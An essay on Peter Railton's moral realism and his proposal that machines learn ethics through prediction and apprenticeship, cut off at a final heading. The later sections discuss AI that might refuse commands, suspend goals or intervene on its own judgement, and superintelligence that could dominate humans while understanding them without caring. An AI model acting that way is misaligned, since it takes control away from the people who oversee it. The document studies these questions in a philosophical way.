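# Peter Railton on moral realism, ethical learning in machines and the risks of AI

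## From moral realism to moral learning, 1986–2017

Peter Railton is a moral philosopher at the University of Michigan who became known in the 1980s for arguing that moral facts are part of the natural world. Since the mid-2010s he has also written about how people learn morality from experience, and whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems could learn it in the same way.

Railton's main field is metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, whether any of them are true, and how anyone could know it. Whether it is wrong to break a promise is a question for ordinary ethics, while metaethicists ask what sort of fact, if any, would make the answer correct. Moral realists hold that such facts exist and do not depend on what anyone believes. Railton defends naturalist moral realism, the view that moral facts are constituted by facts about the natural and social world. Non-naturalists such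 as the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit agree that some moral claims are true, but deny that moral concepts or truths can be reduced to natural ones. Other philosophers reject realism and treat moral judgements as expressions of attitude or as mistakes.

Railton came to ethics from the philosophy of science. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a Princeton doctorate on scientific explanation, under David Lewis. He argues for moral facts in a way familiar from that field, claiming that we have grounds to believe in them if they help to explain what we observe.

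### What is good for a person

*Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) first addresses an old suspicion that facts and values differ in kind. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer had held that people can argue about a moral question only if they presuppose some system of values. Railton answers that science is in the same position, because experience and logic alone do not oblige anyone to prefer one hypothesis to another, so scientists also need standards for choosing among theories.

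David Hume left a harder problem. On one reading of Hume, moral facts would have to give every rational being a reason to act, whatever that being wanted, and ordinary facts don't do that. Railton denies that moral facts must give everyone such a reason. He takes Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats whenever it benefits him, and supposes that this man understands justice perfectly well. The knave uses the concept to predict how other people will behave and admits that his own attitude is unjust, but he doesn't care about justice.

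A realist then has to show that any supposed facts meet two conditions, which Railton calls independence and feedback. Independence means that the facts hold whether or not anyone thinks they do. Feedback means that people can interact with the facts in ways that shape what people perceive, think and do.

Railton starts with what is good for a person, leaving morality aside. For any person A, he imagines A+, the same person with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of A's body, psychology, history and surroundings. He then asks what A+ would want himself to seek if he were in A's actual situation. Asking what A+ wants for himself as he is would give the wrong answer, because A may badly need more information, for example, while A+ has no use for it. The facts about A that A+ would rely on in answering make up A's objective interests, and a thing is good for A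 if and only if it would satisfy one of them.

In Railton's example, Lonnie is travelling abroad and feels wretched. He craves a glass of milk because it is familiar. He is homesick, but he is also dehydrated, which travellers often cannot detect in themselves. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the version of Lonnie who knows all this, also knows how little Lonnie would enjoy clear liquids, but would still want himself to want them if he were in Lonnie's place. So clear liquids are good for Lonnie although he wants milk. The state of his body and surroundings makes them good for him, and Lonnie-Plus is only a device for picking out which facts count.

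Facts of this sort explain why people fare differently. Tad, another traveller in the same state, wants clear liquids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. The difference comes from how well each man's wants match his interests, not from what he believes about the match. Lonnie could be sure that milk would help him and still feel worse after drinking it.

Interests can also reshape wants. Lonnie drinks the milk, feels much worse, and then notices a 7-Up sign in a shop window. He drinks several bottles of lukewarm soda for the familiar taste and feels much better the next morning. After more trips like this he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill, and he may never know why. Railton calls this the wants/interests mechanism. It is the earliest model of learning in his moral philosophy, and it works through trial, error and relief, without any theory of the good. He doesn't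 claim that it works especially well. Wants may differ from interests by any amount, people often never recognise some of their most basic interests, and they can learn from their culture to want what is bad for them.

### Rightness and unrest

Morality concerns conduct that affects several people's interests at once, so Railton defines moral rightness as what it would be rational to approve of, with full and vivid information, if the interests of everyone affected counted equally. He calls this rationality from a social point of view. The theory is consequentialist, meaning that it judges conduct by its results, but it does not reduce good results to happiness. An act or institution is more or less right depending on how close it comes to this ideal.

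Railton argues that a fact about what *ought* to be the case can explain an event. His example is a collapsed roof. Someone explains the collapse by saying that, with the snow that house gets, the rafters ought to have been two-by-eights, not two-by-sixes. This is a good explanation because the "ought" stands for a condition that a roof must meet to stay up, and snow brings down roofs that don't meet it.

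He thinks something similar happens to societies. A social order that heavily discounts a group's interests creates a potential for discontent. Repression may contain it, the group may be too scattered to organise, or its upbringing may have kept its members from wanting what they need. When such obstacles weaken, the discontent emerges, as it did in the rebellions against feudal estates and in later movements for religious freedom, the vote and collective bargaining. Even while everyone still thinks their society just, neglected interests can lead to alienation, low morale and weakening authority. The neglected and their allies then push social norms towards counting more people's interests. Railton was already calling this "moral learning", with qualifications, in 1986.

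His evidence is three broad historical patterns. Moral concern has widened from the tribe towards the species. People have come to justify moral codes by their effects on human interests, rather than by divine command or caste honour. And rules against aggression, theft and promise-breaking, where almost anyone can hurt almost anyone else, were settled earlier than rules against slavery or caste, where power is unequal. The last pattern is the most useful because it concerns where moral learning should fail as well as where it should succeed. Railton does not expect steady progress, and points out that plantation slavery in the New World arose late in history and lasted for hundreds of years. He calls his own accounts "sketchy, one-sided, simple-minded", and concedes that trends this broad cannot distinguish his definition of rightness from close rivals.

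Neil Sinclair (2006), in *Two Kinds of Naturalism in Ethics*, raises a problem beyond thin evidence. He argues that Railton gives no reason to think that rightness and wrongness, as he defines them, explain social events such as unrest in their own right. Suppose someone says that Arcadia is unstable because its institutions are wrong. "Wrong" might name the institutions' disposition to draw disapproval from ideal judges. But ideal judges do not exist, so they cannot cause unrest, and real people who have weighed everyone's objective interests equally are too rare to matter. Or "wrong" might name whatever features of the institutions would draw the disapproval. Those features could be too varied to have a common effect, so Railton needs something that unites them, and he proposes the discounting of some group's interests.

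Sinclair distinguishes three readings of that phrase. If discounting interests means leaving them unsatisfied, it does predict unrest, but it is not the same as wrongness, because interests conflict and even the best arrangement will leave some unmet. If it means failing to count interests equally, it may well coincide with wrongness, but it no longer predicts unrest. Sinclair imagines a rich society whose lawmakers consider only high earners yet pass laws that happen to satisfy everyone. If it means both together, the unmet interests alone still cause the unrest, since knowing that the legislature considered their interests does little to placate people whose needs are unmet.

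Railton's 1986 paper contains part of a reply. Chemists still explain reactions by valence, the combining power of atoms, even though it reduces to atomic physics. A moral property could likewise reduce to facts about interests and still explain things. This resolves the general worry that lower-level facts leave nothing for moral facts to explain, but not Sinclair's worry that the moral category groups the lower-level facts badly.

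A defender of Railton could give a better reply by returning to the example of the roof. Unmet interests explain why people are discontented now, but they do not by themselves explain which arrangements last. If a group goes short because of scarcity, any reform that relieved its discontent would cause about as much elsewhere. But when the cause is that others have ignored the group, some reform would relieve more discontent than it caused, and discontent can push society towards it. Railton's definition measures roughly this gap between how a society treats people's interests and how it could treat them. The gap might well predict the direction of reform better than the number of frustrated people would, but this is an empirical question that neither philosopher tests.

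Sinclair also suggests a weaker position that Railton could take. A naturalist could give up the claim that moral facts explain revolutions and claim only that they sometimes explain moral beliefs. For example, a man called Donnie learns a false moral belief from his mother as a child, later realises what informed and impartial judges would approve of, and changes his mind. The moral fact is part of the explanation of his new belief, and that is enough for moral knowledge. Railton wanted more than this in 1986, but it is nearly all he needs for his later work on learning, although he could no longer use history as something like experimental evidence.

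### The exchange with Parfit

Parfit had a different worry, that nothing would really matter if naturalism were true. The review of *On What Matters Volume III* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes one of his arguments, the Triviality Objection. If being right and minimising suffering were the same property, a person who told us so would be telling us only that a property is identical with itself. Yet the claim seems to convey something important that we might not have known.

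Railton replied in "Two Sides of the Metaethical Mountain", his chapter in *Does Anything Really Matter?*, a 2017 collection edited by Peter Singer. Sepielli, who reviewed the book, explains that Railton treats concepts as something like job descriptions. The job description for heat includes melting solids, turning liquids into gases and producing certain sensations, and scientists made a real discovery when they found that molecular energy does that job. The concept of what one has most reason to do also has a job description, which includes a privileged role in deliberation and some paradigm cases. Someone who finds out which natural properties do that job learns something substantial.

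Parfit thought the comparison failed because the concept of heat has a gap that science can fill, whereas "whatever makes acts right" describes what makes them right, not rightness itself. He suggested that Railton widen his view to include rightness as a further property, though one that adds nothing to an inventory of what exists. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Railton had no objection to talking that way, so long as nobody treated the extra "property" as an extra thing in the world.

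In the Future of Life Institute interview *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), Railton gave an analogy with biology that helps explain the settlement. The concept of an organism concerns functions such as metabolism and reproduction. It can't be defined by a list of molecules, since silicon might serve as well as carbon. Still, every organism we know of is a physical system, and life doesn't require adding a vital spirit to matter. Railton thinks value works the same way. Normative concepts can't be translated into natural ones, but natural states of affairs satisfy them. Pain is bad because of what it is like, and he says Parfit would have given the same explanation. Parfit had pictured Kantians and utilitarians climbing one mountain from different sides. Railton told him that naturalists and non-naturalists were doing the same, and by Railton's account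 Parfit agreed.

The reconciliation was partly verbal, since it left open what moral words refer to. It also shifted Railton's emphasis. In 1986 he had offered naturalistic definitions of "good" and "right", though he meant them as proposed reforms rather than reports of what the words already mean.

Parfit and Railton never agreed about moral intuition, and this disagreement matters most for what came next. Parfit, like Singer, believed that reason can grasp basic moral truths directly, without experience, through what they called rational intuition. Railton thought an intuition was more like a native speaker's sense of grammar, a large body of knowledge that the speaker cannot state as simple principles.

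### Intuition as something learned

He had been developing that idea since "The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale" (2014), an article in the journal *Ethics*. The title plays on that of a 2001 paper by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argued that people mostly reach moral verdicts by gut feeling and find reasons afterwards. Railton can accept that feeling often comes first, but he disputes that this makes the verdict irrational. On his account, emotion is part of a learning system that forms expectations about what will go well or badly, compares them with what happens, and corrects them. A person who feels uneasy about a plan may be drawing on years of dealings with other people, and may be right even without being able to say what the evidence is.

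This sets him against the dual-process view of the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene and others, who divide moral thinking into quick, largely emotional responses and slower, deliberate reasoning. Greene compares the two to a camera's automatic settings and its manual mode. He thinks the quick responses are efficient in familiar conditions but clumsy elsewhere, and that they often depend on things that should not matter much, such as whether one harms a man by pushing him with one's own hands. For unfamiliar problems he recommends manual mode, which in practice means weighing costs and benefits.

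Railton accepts that some judgements are quick and others slow, but he disputes the assumption that the quick ones are crude. Researchers on learning distinguish a model-free learner, which only raises or lowers an action's score according to past rewards, from a model-based learner, which builds a model of how its surroundings work and uses it to try out actions. If moral intuitions came from model-free learning, Greene's distrust of them would be reasonable. In *Moral Learning*, a paper in the journal *Cognition* that followed a 2015 workshop on the subject at Michigan, Railton (2017) collects evidence that even animals go beyond model-free learning.

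Much of it concerns rats in mazes. While a rat rests, the cells that map the maze become active again along routes the rat has run and some it has never run, and the map begins to include short cuts. When the rat nears a fork, activity in the map runs ahead down the alternative paths. If the rat then doesn't hear the food-tray click it expected, activity spreads down the other arm and the animal turns round. The rat does all this without reasoning it could state, so a response given without a stated reason is not necessarily mere habit. Railton thinks people learn a comparable inner model for social life, a "causal-evaluative model" of situations and agents that lets them simulate an action and judge its likely results. He saw further support in polls of his own students on the "trolley problem", a family of imagined cases about sacrificing one person to save five.

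Railton explains what makes such learning moral by listing features that rival moral theories share. This lets him avoid first deciding which theory is correct, which seems necessary because to learn something is to get it right. Moral thinking aims to be impartial, general and consistent. It does not rest on special authority, it guides thought and action, and it treats harm and benefit to those affected as relevant in their own right. Someone whose thinking comes to have these features is learning morality, whichever theory turns out best.

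The evidence that people acquire such thinking early comes from research on children. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Railton says that infants track how adults treat them and how helpful and competent adults are towards third parties, and use this to choose whom to learn from. Children of three or four will raise their hands before speaking if a substitute teacher tells them to. If the teacher tells them to jab a neighbour with a pencil, they balk and explain that it would harm the other child. Railton concludes that moral understanding needs no innate moral faculty. In the abstract of his talk *Moral Learning as a Fundamental Cognitive Capacity*, he makes the same case against evolutionary accounts that look for inherited moral dispositions, suggesting that the general-purpose learning by which foraging animals weigh their options may underlie much of moral thought.

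The studies of children bear more directly on morality than the maze experiments do. A rat's map serves the rat, however rich it is, while what an infant represents does not centre on the infant. But even a wholly selfish infant would benefit from knowing who helps whom, so representing others impartially does not amount to caring about them impartially. Railton himself calls these representations "quasi-moral". To explain how people get from such representations to concern for others, he relies on Hume's account of sympathy, in which people simulate being in someone else's place and the simulation produces feeling.

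### Whether to trust what one has learned

*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, a paper in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, accepts Railton's view that moral intuitions may well come from surprisingly sophisticated learning mechanisms, but disputes the conclusions he draws from it. The paper argues that this origin does not by itself entitle philosophers to rest arguments on their intuitions without giving reasons to trust them.

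Railton's own examples support the objection. In the 2020 interview he recalls that heterosexual people of his generation could believe all kinds of things about gay people because they knowingly met so few. Their learning systems were working from a bad dataset, and their judgement improved when many gay people made their orientation known. Feedback is a further difficulty. A slave owner who intuitively approves of slavery gets very little correction, unlike a rat that expects food and finds none, because the slave owner's error harms other people. Railton made much the same point in 1986, when he wrote that where conflicts of interest follow differences in power, the dominant moral views are unlikely to be the socially rational ones.

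Railton can give two answers. The first is that everybody must begin with default trust, a disposition to rely on one's faculties while remaining open to correction. Following Hume, he argues that reasoning depends on untaught mental habits as much as feeling does, so a person who refused to trust any such habit could not reason either. This shows that we have to begin by trusting something, but not that any particular intuition deserves trust. The second answer, which dates from 1986, tests particular intuitions by asking where they came from. If pressures that favour counting everyone's interests play no real role in the best explanation of an intuition, that is a reason to doubt it, however firmly one holds it.

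Hutton (2025), in *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge*, adds that people with unreliable emotions can still form reliable ethical beliefs if they notice the warning signs that often accompany a misplaced emotion, such as discomfort at their own anger or the reactions of others. But Hutton limits the claim to moderately virtuous people who have cultivated that skill. Together, these replies support the modest position that a learned intuition is evidence, with its weight depending on the experience behind it and on how well the person checks it. The objection still succeeds against anyone whose only defence of intuition is that the learning process is sophisticated.

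### Other learners

Very little in this account ties moral learning to human beings. Such learning requires no special moral organ, and Railton cites programs that learned to play Atari games and Go as evidence of the power of learning from experience. If natural facts about what helps and harms people constitute moral facts, and general-purpose learners pick up those facts from experience, then a machine with suitable experience might learn them too, as Railton said outright in 2020.

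The 1986 paper also suggests two problems for machines that learn ethics. First, feedback depends on the learner as well as on the facts. Lonnie could feel in his stomach that he had made a mistake, but a machine that gave him bad advice would feel nothing and would have to learn of its mistake from him or from an accurate model of him. Second, the knave knows what justice is but has no reason to act on it, and Railton doesn't consider this ignorance or irrationality. By the same reasoning, a machine could acquire moral knowledge and remain indifferent to it, so its designers would have to attend to its motives as well as its learning.

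## "Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial", 2016–2020

In October 2016 Railton gave a talk called "Machine Morality: Building or Learning?" at a two-day conference on the ethics of AI at New York University, in a session on building morality into machines (NYU, 2016). In the abstract he says engineers should replace the usual question of how to build ethics into robots with the question of how to build robots that can learn it, and what starting assumptions and experience those robots would need. He allows that full moral learning by machines may be a long way off, but says autonomous systems already play a large enough part in people's lives to need a partial version.

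The talk became *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (Railton 2020), the first chapter of *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which the NYU philosopher S. Matthew Liao edited for Oxford University Press. Railton starts from the fact that machines increasingly drive cars, care for people at home, and hire and fire workers. Nobody would ordinarily give these jobs to a person who lacked sensitivity to ethical concerns. He defines that sensitivity as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features of situations, actions, agents and outcomes, and to respond to them appropriately.

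Railton then asks how ethics could be a core part of a machine's intelligence. If engineers added ethical principles only after building a generally intelligent system, someone else could remove them and the system would still work as well.

### The argument

Railton does not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Infants learn about language, causes and other minds largely by prediction. They form expectations, notice when events don't fit, and adjust. The world has structure, so an infant who predicts better comes to represent that structure, including causes and intentions that nobody can see directly.
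2. This kind of learning needs curiosity and default trust. Curiosity makes a failed expectation uncomfortable even when nothing the infant wants is at stake. Default trust gets the process started, since she can't check her eyes or memory without using them, and can't find out whom to rely on without relying on someone.
3. Other people are the most important part of an infant's surroundings. To predict them well she needs a model of what they want, believe and intend, and it can't just be a projection of her own mind. Ethical judgement draws on the same model, so ethical competence grows with general competence.
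4. Children use this competence independently. At three or four they refuse harmful orders from adults. They also share winnings with a partner whom an adult has treated unfairly, and they try to stop one person from wronging another.
5. Nothing essential here is peculiar to humans. Any group of agents can gain from trust and cooperation that remain open to correction.
6. A machine with similar starting dispositions and enough social experience could therefore learn ethics in the course of learning everything else. Its designers could not easily remove its ethical responsiveness without damaging its intelligence.

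Railton supports the claim about prediction with the history of research on language. Many linguists held that children hear too little speech to work out a grammar, and so must be born with one. Railton replies that a baby could not use an innate grammar until it could pick out words from a continuous stream of sound, which already takes a great deal of learning. Neural networks have since learned much of the structure of language from text, using general methods and no built-in grammar. He suggests that moral understanding may not need a special module either.

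The link with ethics is clearest with intention. Suppose a child sees one adult hurt another. Whether the adult meant to do it affects what the child should expect next, whether the adult is a good person to learn from, and whether the act was wrong. Railton cites evidence that infants use cues about intention for all three purposes by the end of their first year. He also cites brain-imaging studies in which ethical judgement draws on the same network of regions as memory, imagining the future and working out what other people think. He considers it much too early for a definitive picture, however.

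He also mentions a "dark side". As infants come to understand social relations better, they start to favour what is familiar and later the people they see as their own group. Railton doubts that this preference is innate and thinks shared activities can weaken it. But the preference means a learner can become less impartial while getting better at understanding people.

### The classroom polls

For evidence about adults, Railton polled his undergraduates at Michigan over a number of years. They used wireless keypads during lectures to answer trolley questions, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone takes an action that will kill one other person.

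In Switch, you can pull a lever to divert a trolley from five workers to a sidetrack where one worker is standing. In Footbridge, you can stop the trolley by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of pulling the lever but not of pushing the man. One early explanation was that pushing the man uses him as a means, whereas the worker on the sidetrack dies as a side effect. Loop challenges this explanation. In this case, the sidetrack curves back to the main line, and the trolley would still reach the five if it did not hit a large worker on the loop and stop. Saving the five depends on hitting him, just as it depends on hitting the man in Footbridge, yet students approve of pulling the lever in Loop as readily as in Switch.

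Greene and other dual-process psychologists offered a different explanation, that people recoil from killing with their own muscular force. Railton answers with two more cases. In Beckon, a large man across the track can't see the trolley. If you beckon to him, he will step onto the track and die, and his body will save the five. In Wave, you wave the five workers off the track, but another worker sees the same gesture, steps onto the track and dies. You touch nobody in either case, yet the students respond to the two cases very differently.

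Railton also asked how learning that a roommate had done each of these things would affect their trust.

| Case | Students who say one should act | Trust in a roommate who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | about 80% | mostly unchanged |
| Loop | about 80% | mostly unchanged |
| Wave | 70–90% | mostly unchanged |
| Footbridge | about 25% | lower for 70–80% of students |
| Beckon | 30–40% | lower, much as in Footbridge |

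He then asked the students to imagine visiting the dead person's family. After Switch, Loop or Wave, they mostly expected to feel regret and guilt, and some thought the family might understand. After Footbridge or Beckon, they expected regret and shame, and little understanding. Railton takes the shame as a sign that students think these actions reveal a defective character. He infers that people making an ethical judgement consider the agent as well as the act, using their causal-evaluative models to ask what sort of person would do this and whether they could see themselves doing it. He thinks the distrust may be accurate, because in personality studies people who would push the man score higher on average on psychopathy scales and lower on altruism, although he also cites work that qualifies this finding.

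Railton says these were "hardly controlled experiments" and treats the results as merely suggestive. Larger surveys support the general pattern better than his exact numbers. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to three such dilemmas and found the same qualitative pattern in every country, though its strength varied considerably. According to *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of a horticultural community in Nicaragua, about four-fifths of people in earlier samples would pull the lever, as in Railton's classes. About half would push the man, twice Railton's figure.

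The polls leave two other explanations open. Students may distrust the roommate because they already think the action wrong, rather than the other way round. About 75% condemn the push and 70–80% would trust the pusher less, as one would expect if the verdict came first. The old distinction between means and side effects also explains the verdicts better than Railton allows. The man's death in Beckon is a means of saving the five, while the death in Wave is a side effect, so the distinction fits the verdicts in every case except Loop. Railton mentions in a note that verdicts on Loop may depend on the order in which people hear the cases.

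In his last poll, Railton asked students about two rules for a self-driving car with one passenger. Both would make the car swerve to avoid five people in a crosswalk. Under the first rule it would kill a person on a side walkway, and under the second it would hit a concrete wall and kill its passenger. Over several years, approval of the first rule stayed at 70–80%, while approval of the second rose from 35% to 65%. The gap also closed within a single term as the class discussed the rules, whereas discussion barely changed the trolley verdicts. Railton suggests that students at first thought of the car as a person, and later saw only a choice between general rules, with no reason to favour the passenger.

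That may be right, but the comparison with the trolley cases is loose. Neither rule uses anyone's death as a means, so the students' early resistance to sacrificing the passenger may have come from something else, such as imagining themselves in the car. The students were also different each year.

### Rules, preferences and apprenticeship

If Railton is right about the polls, people can judge consistently without being able to state a rule that covers their judgements. This is one reason he doubts that engineers can program ethics into a machine as a set of principles. Philosophers still disagree about the fundamental principles. Even if they agreed, someone would have to decide what counts as a harm in a particular case, how to compare it with a benefit, and when changed circumstances release someone from a promise. These decisions take ethical understanding that the principles don't contain.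 More specific rules don't solve the problem. W. D. Ross, whose theory Railton considers perhaps the closest to Western common sense, listed several basic duties but held that no strict rule determines which duty outweighs another when they conflict, and he left that judgement to intuition.

In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Railton compares this with disagreement about evidence. Statisticians and philosophers of science dispute which theory of evidence is correct, but engineers can still build a robot that learns about its surroundings, and they would do well to have it rely on what the leading theories agree on. He recommends the same approach for ethics, partly because he thinks his own moral views may well be wrong.

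He is equally doubtful about designing machines to align themselves with the preferences or values of the people they meet. Children don't learn ethics this way, since they sometimes reject what adults want. Averaging public opinion wouldn't help either, because average opinion was very different two or three centuries ago and we think it has improved in some ways since. In the interview he imagines a machine looking after an elderly person who has a worrying vital sign but doesn't want the doctor to know. Railton would like the machine to consider whether this preference is in the person's interest, though he accepts that it could get this wrong. The example is awkward for him because adults are normally entitled to keep medical information private, even when this is unwise.

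Railton objects to only one kind of alignment. He supports alignment in the sense of making a machine's conduct fit what is right.

His alternative is to give machines curiosity and default trust or cooperativeness, and let them learn from human life. A machine could watch people for countless hours and try to predict what they would do in the next instant, then second, then minute. It could compete with humans at predicting events or telling credible stories, while a judge tried to identify the machine's answers. It could also work as an apprentice or partner in shared tasks. A self-driving car in a crowded parking lot during the holidays has to read other drivers' intentions and balance forcefulness with deference. Railton says that he has no expertise in engineering any of this.

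Learning ethics through prediction has a weakness, because a machine that must pass for human gains as much from reproducing people's prejudices as their fairness. Symons makes a related point in *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a review essay on Liao's volume. He takes Railton to mean that one becomes a moral agent by conforming to the judgements and practices of a moral community, and says that large language models are arguably already trained to do this. But whoever chooses the training material makes moral decisions, and a machine that learns from unfiltered internet text is likely to become vulgar and racist. Symons concludes that artificial learners need teachers who can criticise the norms of their own community, and that moral philosophers therefore have more to contribute than Railton suggests.

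Symons makes Railton sound more conformist than he is, since Railton puts so much weight on children who defy authority, but the point about teachers is still right. Children who refuse an order to hurt someone have had years of practice with people who cry, complain and stop playing with them. A machine that only watches gets no such practice, so apprenticeship is the more promising part of the proposal.

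In *Reseña de Liao, M. (ed.), 2020, Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Massaguer Gómez calls the approach in Railton's chapter "bottom-up", in contrast to proposals that fix a machine's priorities in advance. He compares it with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's idea that machines should remain uncertain about human goals, and thinks that both may suit limited AI but would be hard to apply to superintelligence. In *Moral machines* (2020), another chapter of the volume, Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor argue that safety researchers should aim in the long run for machines with something like virtue or moral character, rather than for value alignment. Railton's view is close to theirs, since he also thinks that people judge actions partly by the character behind them.

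### Could a machine be intelligent without ethics?

The main challenge to Railton's central claim comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also spoke at the 2016 conference. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A machine could use that skill to make paperclips or count the grains of sand on a beach.

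Bostrom anticipates the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover moral facts and act on them. He thinks that even if such facts exist and motivate anyone who fully understands them, a machine might reason perfectly about means and ends but lack whatever faculty it needs to understand them fully.

Railton never discusses the orthogonality thesis by name, and his chapter doesn't strictly contradict it. Bostrom's claim is about which minds are logically possible, while Railton says only that ethical responsiveness *could* be hard to remove from minds that acquire their intelligence by living and working with others. His chapter conflicts more sharply with *General purpose intelligence: arguing the orthogonality thesis*, which goes beyond logical possibility. It argues that if humans can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals,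 and that the same holds for any superintelligence they could build directly or indirectly. Another version of the paper, *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics 1*, points to highly intelligent scientists who did evil, including Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who became the Unabomber.

Railton accepts that manipulative people can be intelligent and prosper for long periods, but he thinks they do so by exploiting a community of inquirers that others maintain. Building such a community, and making it as good as possible at gaining knowledge, is a different achievement and closer to what AI researchers ultimately want. He cites experiments with trust games, in which players gain by relying on one another. Manipulative people tend to play the narrowly self-interested strategy, but no known human society plays mainly that way, and the societies that cooperate best depart from it furthest. Similarly,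 self-driving cars would learn to drive safely much sooner by pooling their data than by keeping it private for competitive advantage.

This is a good argument that a society of exploiters would learn less than a society of cooperators. It does not show that a single exploiter among cooperators would learn less, which is the case people worry about. It also leaves open who has to be in the community. A thousand copies of one program could share with each other everything they learned and still be indifferent to human beings.

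Bostrom's paper gives Railton some unexpected support. Bostrom thinks agents will usually protect their final goals from change, but he notes an exception. An agent may miss out on valuable deals if potential partners can't trust it, so it might make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. A machine that started with purely selfish reasons would then keep its word as an end in itself. But it would have a reason to adopt this goal only while its partners had something to offer and some way to check.

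Railton's other evidence is about psychopathy. He says that psychopaths, contrary to their popular image, have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and the ability to foresee bad outcomes, even for themselves. If ethical and general intelligence develop together, damage to one should affect the other. He calls the evidence suggestive, and other research makes it look weaker. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* describes the association between psychopathy and measured intelligence as generally weak, and notes that total scores may hide components that relate to intelligence in different directions.

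This matters because callousness, rather than impulsiveness, resembles a machine's indifference to people. Silverio, Lyons and Burton (2023), in *Dangerously Intelligent*, report that callous, unemotional psychopathy is associated with success in education and work, while the impulsive kind is associated with crime and harmful behaviour. In *Psychopathy and Decision-Making*, a study of offenders, antisocial scores correlated negatively with performance on a gambling task (−0.35), but callousness had no significant relation to performance. Callous people don't seem to have the cognitive impairment that Railton's argument needs. Even if they did, it might result from how human brains develop and have no parallel in a machine.

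The chapter gives good reasons to think that a capable social machine would *understand* what matters to people, but much weaker reasons to think that it would care. Railton's definition of sensitivity covers both detecting ethical features and responding to them appropriately. His argument from prediction supports only the detecting, since a machine, like Hume's knave, could know what matters to people without giving it any weight. Railton writes that a machine could model other people's inner states without sharing their feelings, and could accord "intrinsic weight" to their goals when it chooses what to do. But modelling people accurately doesn't require a machine to give their goals that weight. In the interview he concedes a similar point about people, that moral competence doesn't guarantee good behaviour, just as competence in a language doesn't guarantee honesty.

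*Bounded Morality* (2026) has the same limit. It proposes machines whose moral reasoning expands with their computing capacity, but it addresses only how well they can reason and deliberately leaves open which values they should hold.

Steve Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University, tried to close the gap at the same 2016 conference. According to his abstract in the NYU programme, nobody can program a complex final goal directly, so a superintelligence would have to learn its own goals and therefore reason about them. He argues that because software minds can copy themselves and swap memories, a superintelligence would find no sharp line between its own goals and those of others, which would incline it towards impartiality. Petersen addresses motivation, which Railton mostly leaves aside. But copying and swapping memories would blur only the lines between programs, not the line between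 programs and people.

In Railton's account, motivation comes mainly from starting dispositions. Toddlers help strangers without encouragement or reward, and he wants machines to begin with a similar cooperativeness. If they did, and if working with people strengthened it, they might well come to care in whatever sense machines can. But the designers would have supplied that disposition, and designers with other aims could leave it out. In *Do we have agents already?*, slides that assign the chapter to students, Moore and Gottlieb ask whether an artificial moral agent needs only some motivation or must be motivated to attend to socially significant features. Curiosity would be enough to make a machine attend to such features, so a designer who wanted a machine to understand people without caring about them could keep the curiosity and omit the cooperativeness.

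## Autonomy, misuse and superintelligence, 2017–2022

A machine that understood people without caring about them could do them great harm, either on its own or on behalf of whoever controlled it. Railton discussed both dangers before he signed the 2023 statement on extinction, although neither was the main subject of his work on AI.

Railton had met people who worried about the risks of AI. In his 2020 chapter, he thanks Bostrom and Russell, among others, for discussions at the New York conference. According to his CV, he then spoke at a Montreal conference on responsible AI development in November 2017, to computer scientists at the University of Montreal in January 2018, and at a Future of Life Institute conference on the ethics of AI in Puerto Rico in January 2019. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a disaster from which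 humanity could never recover.

### Machines that can refuse

Early in the chapter, Railton says that safety may require machines that can refuse certain commands. They might also need to be less than certain about the goals people give them, so that they notice mounting evidence of harm, bias or malfunction and can suspend the goal or ask for advice. He grants that a highly capable agent with enough independence to question its goals is dangerous, but thinks that one with no independence is more dangerous. He argues by comparison with raising a child, since few parents would want a clever child who did whatever anyone told her.

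The comparison supports some independence but doesn't settle how much. Everything Railton mentions in this passage is a way of stopping. If a machine mistakenly refuses an order or suspends a task, people usually lose some time and can do the job another way, whereas a mistaken action that nobody asked for may cause irreversible damage. Railton doesn't distinguish the freedom to stop from the freedom to intervene, and his later proposals increasingly need the freedom to intervene.

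Railton expects people to have to negotiate with capable machines, much as they already do with governments, corporations and universities. These bodies have goals and much information but no unified consciousness or feelings, and outsiders often can't tell how they reach decisions. Societies have learned to live with them by developing institutions and norms to counterbalance them, though he calls this a work in progress. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a corporation acts through people who can leak its plans, go on strike or testify against it, and a machine that acted through other machines wouldn't have that weakness.

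At the end of the chapter, Railton returns to two dangers: superintelligence, an AI system far beyond human abilities in most fields, and the nearer threat of AI used by people who would rather dominate than share. He thinks that only a robust community of cooperating humans and machines can meet either threat. In the long run, such a community should know more and adapt faster than a society that subordinates the many to the few and suppresses other points of view. Superintelligent machines should also be able to see that humans are worth more as partners than as "peons or fodder", especially if the machines have grown up among us.

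Railton says we can only speculate about this. His argument is weakest for superintelligence, because the long run may be too late if a dominating system has to win only once. Humans are also worth having as partners only while they offer something the machine can't get more easily without them, and that becomes less likely the further it surpasses them. The argument works better against human tyrants, who do cut themselves off from what their subjects know.

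### What a machine would have to learn

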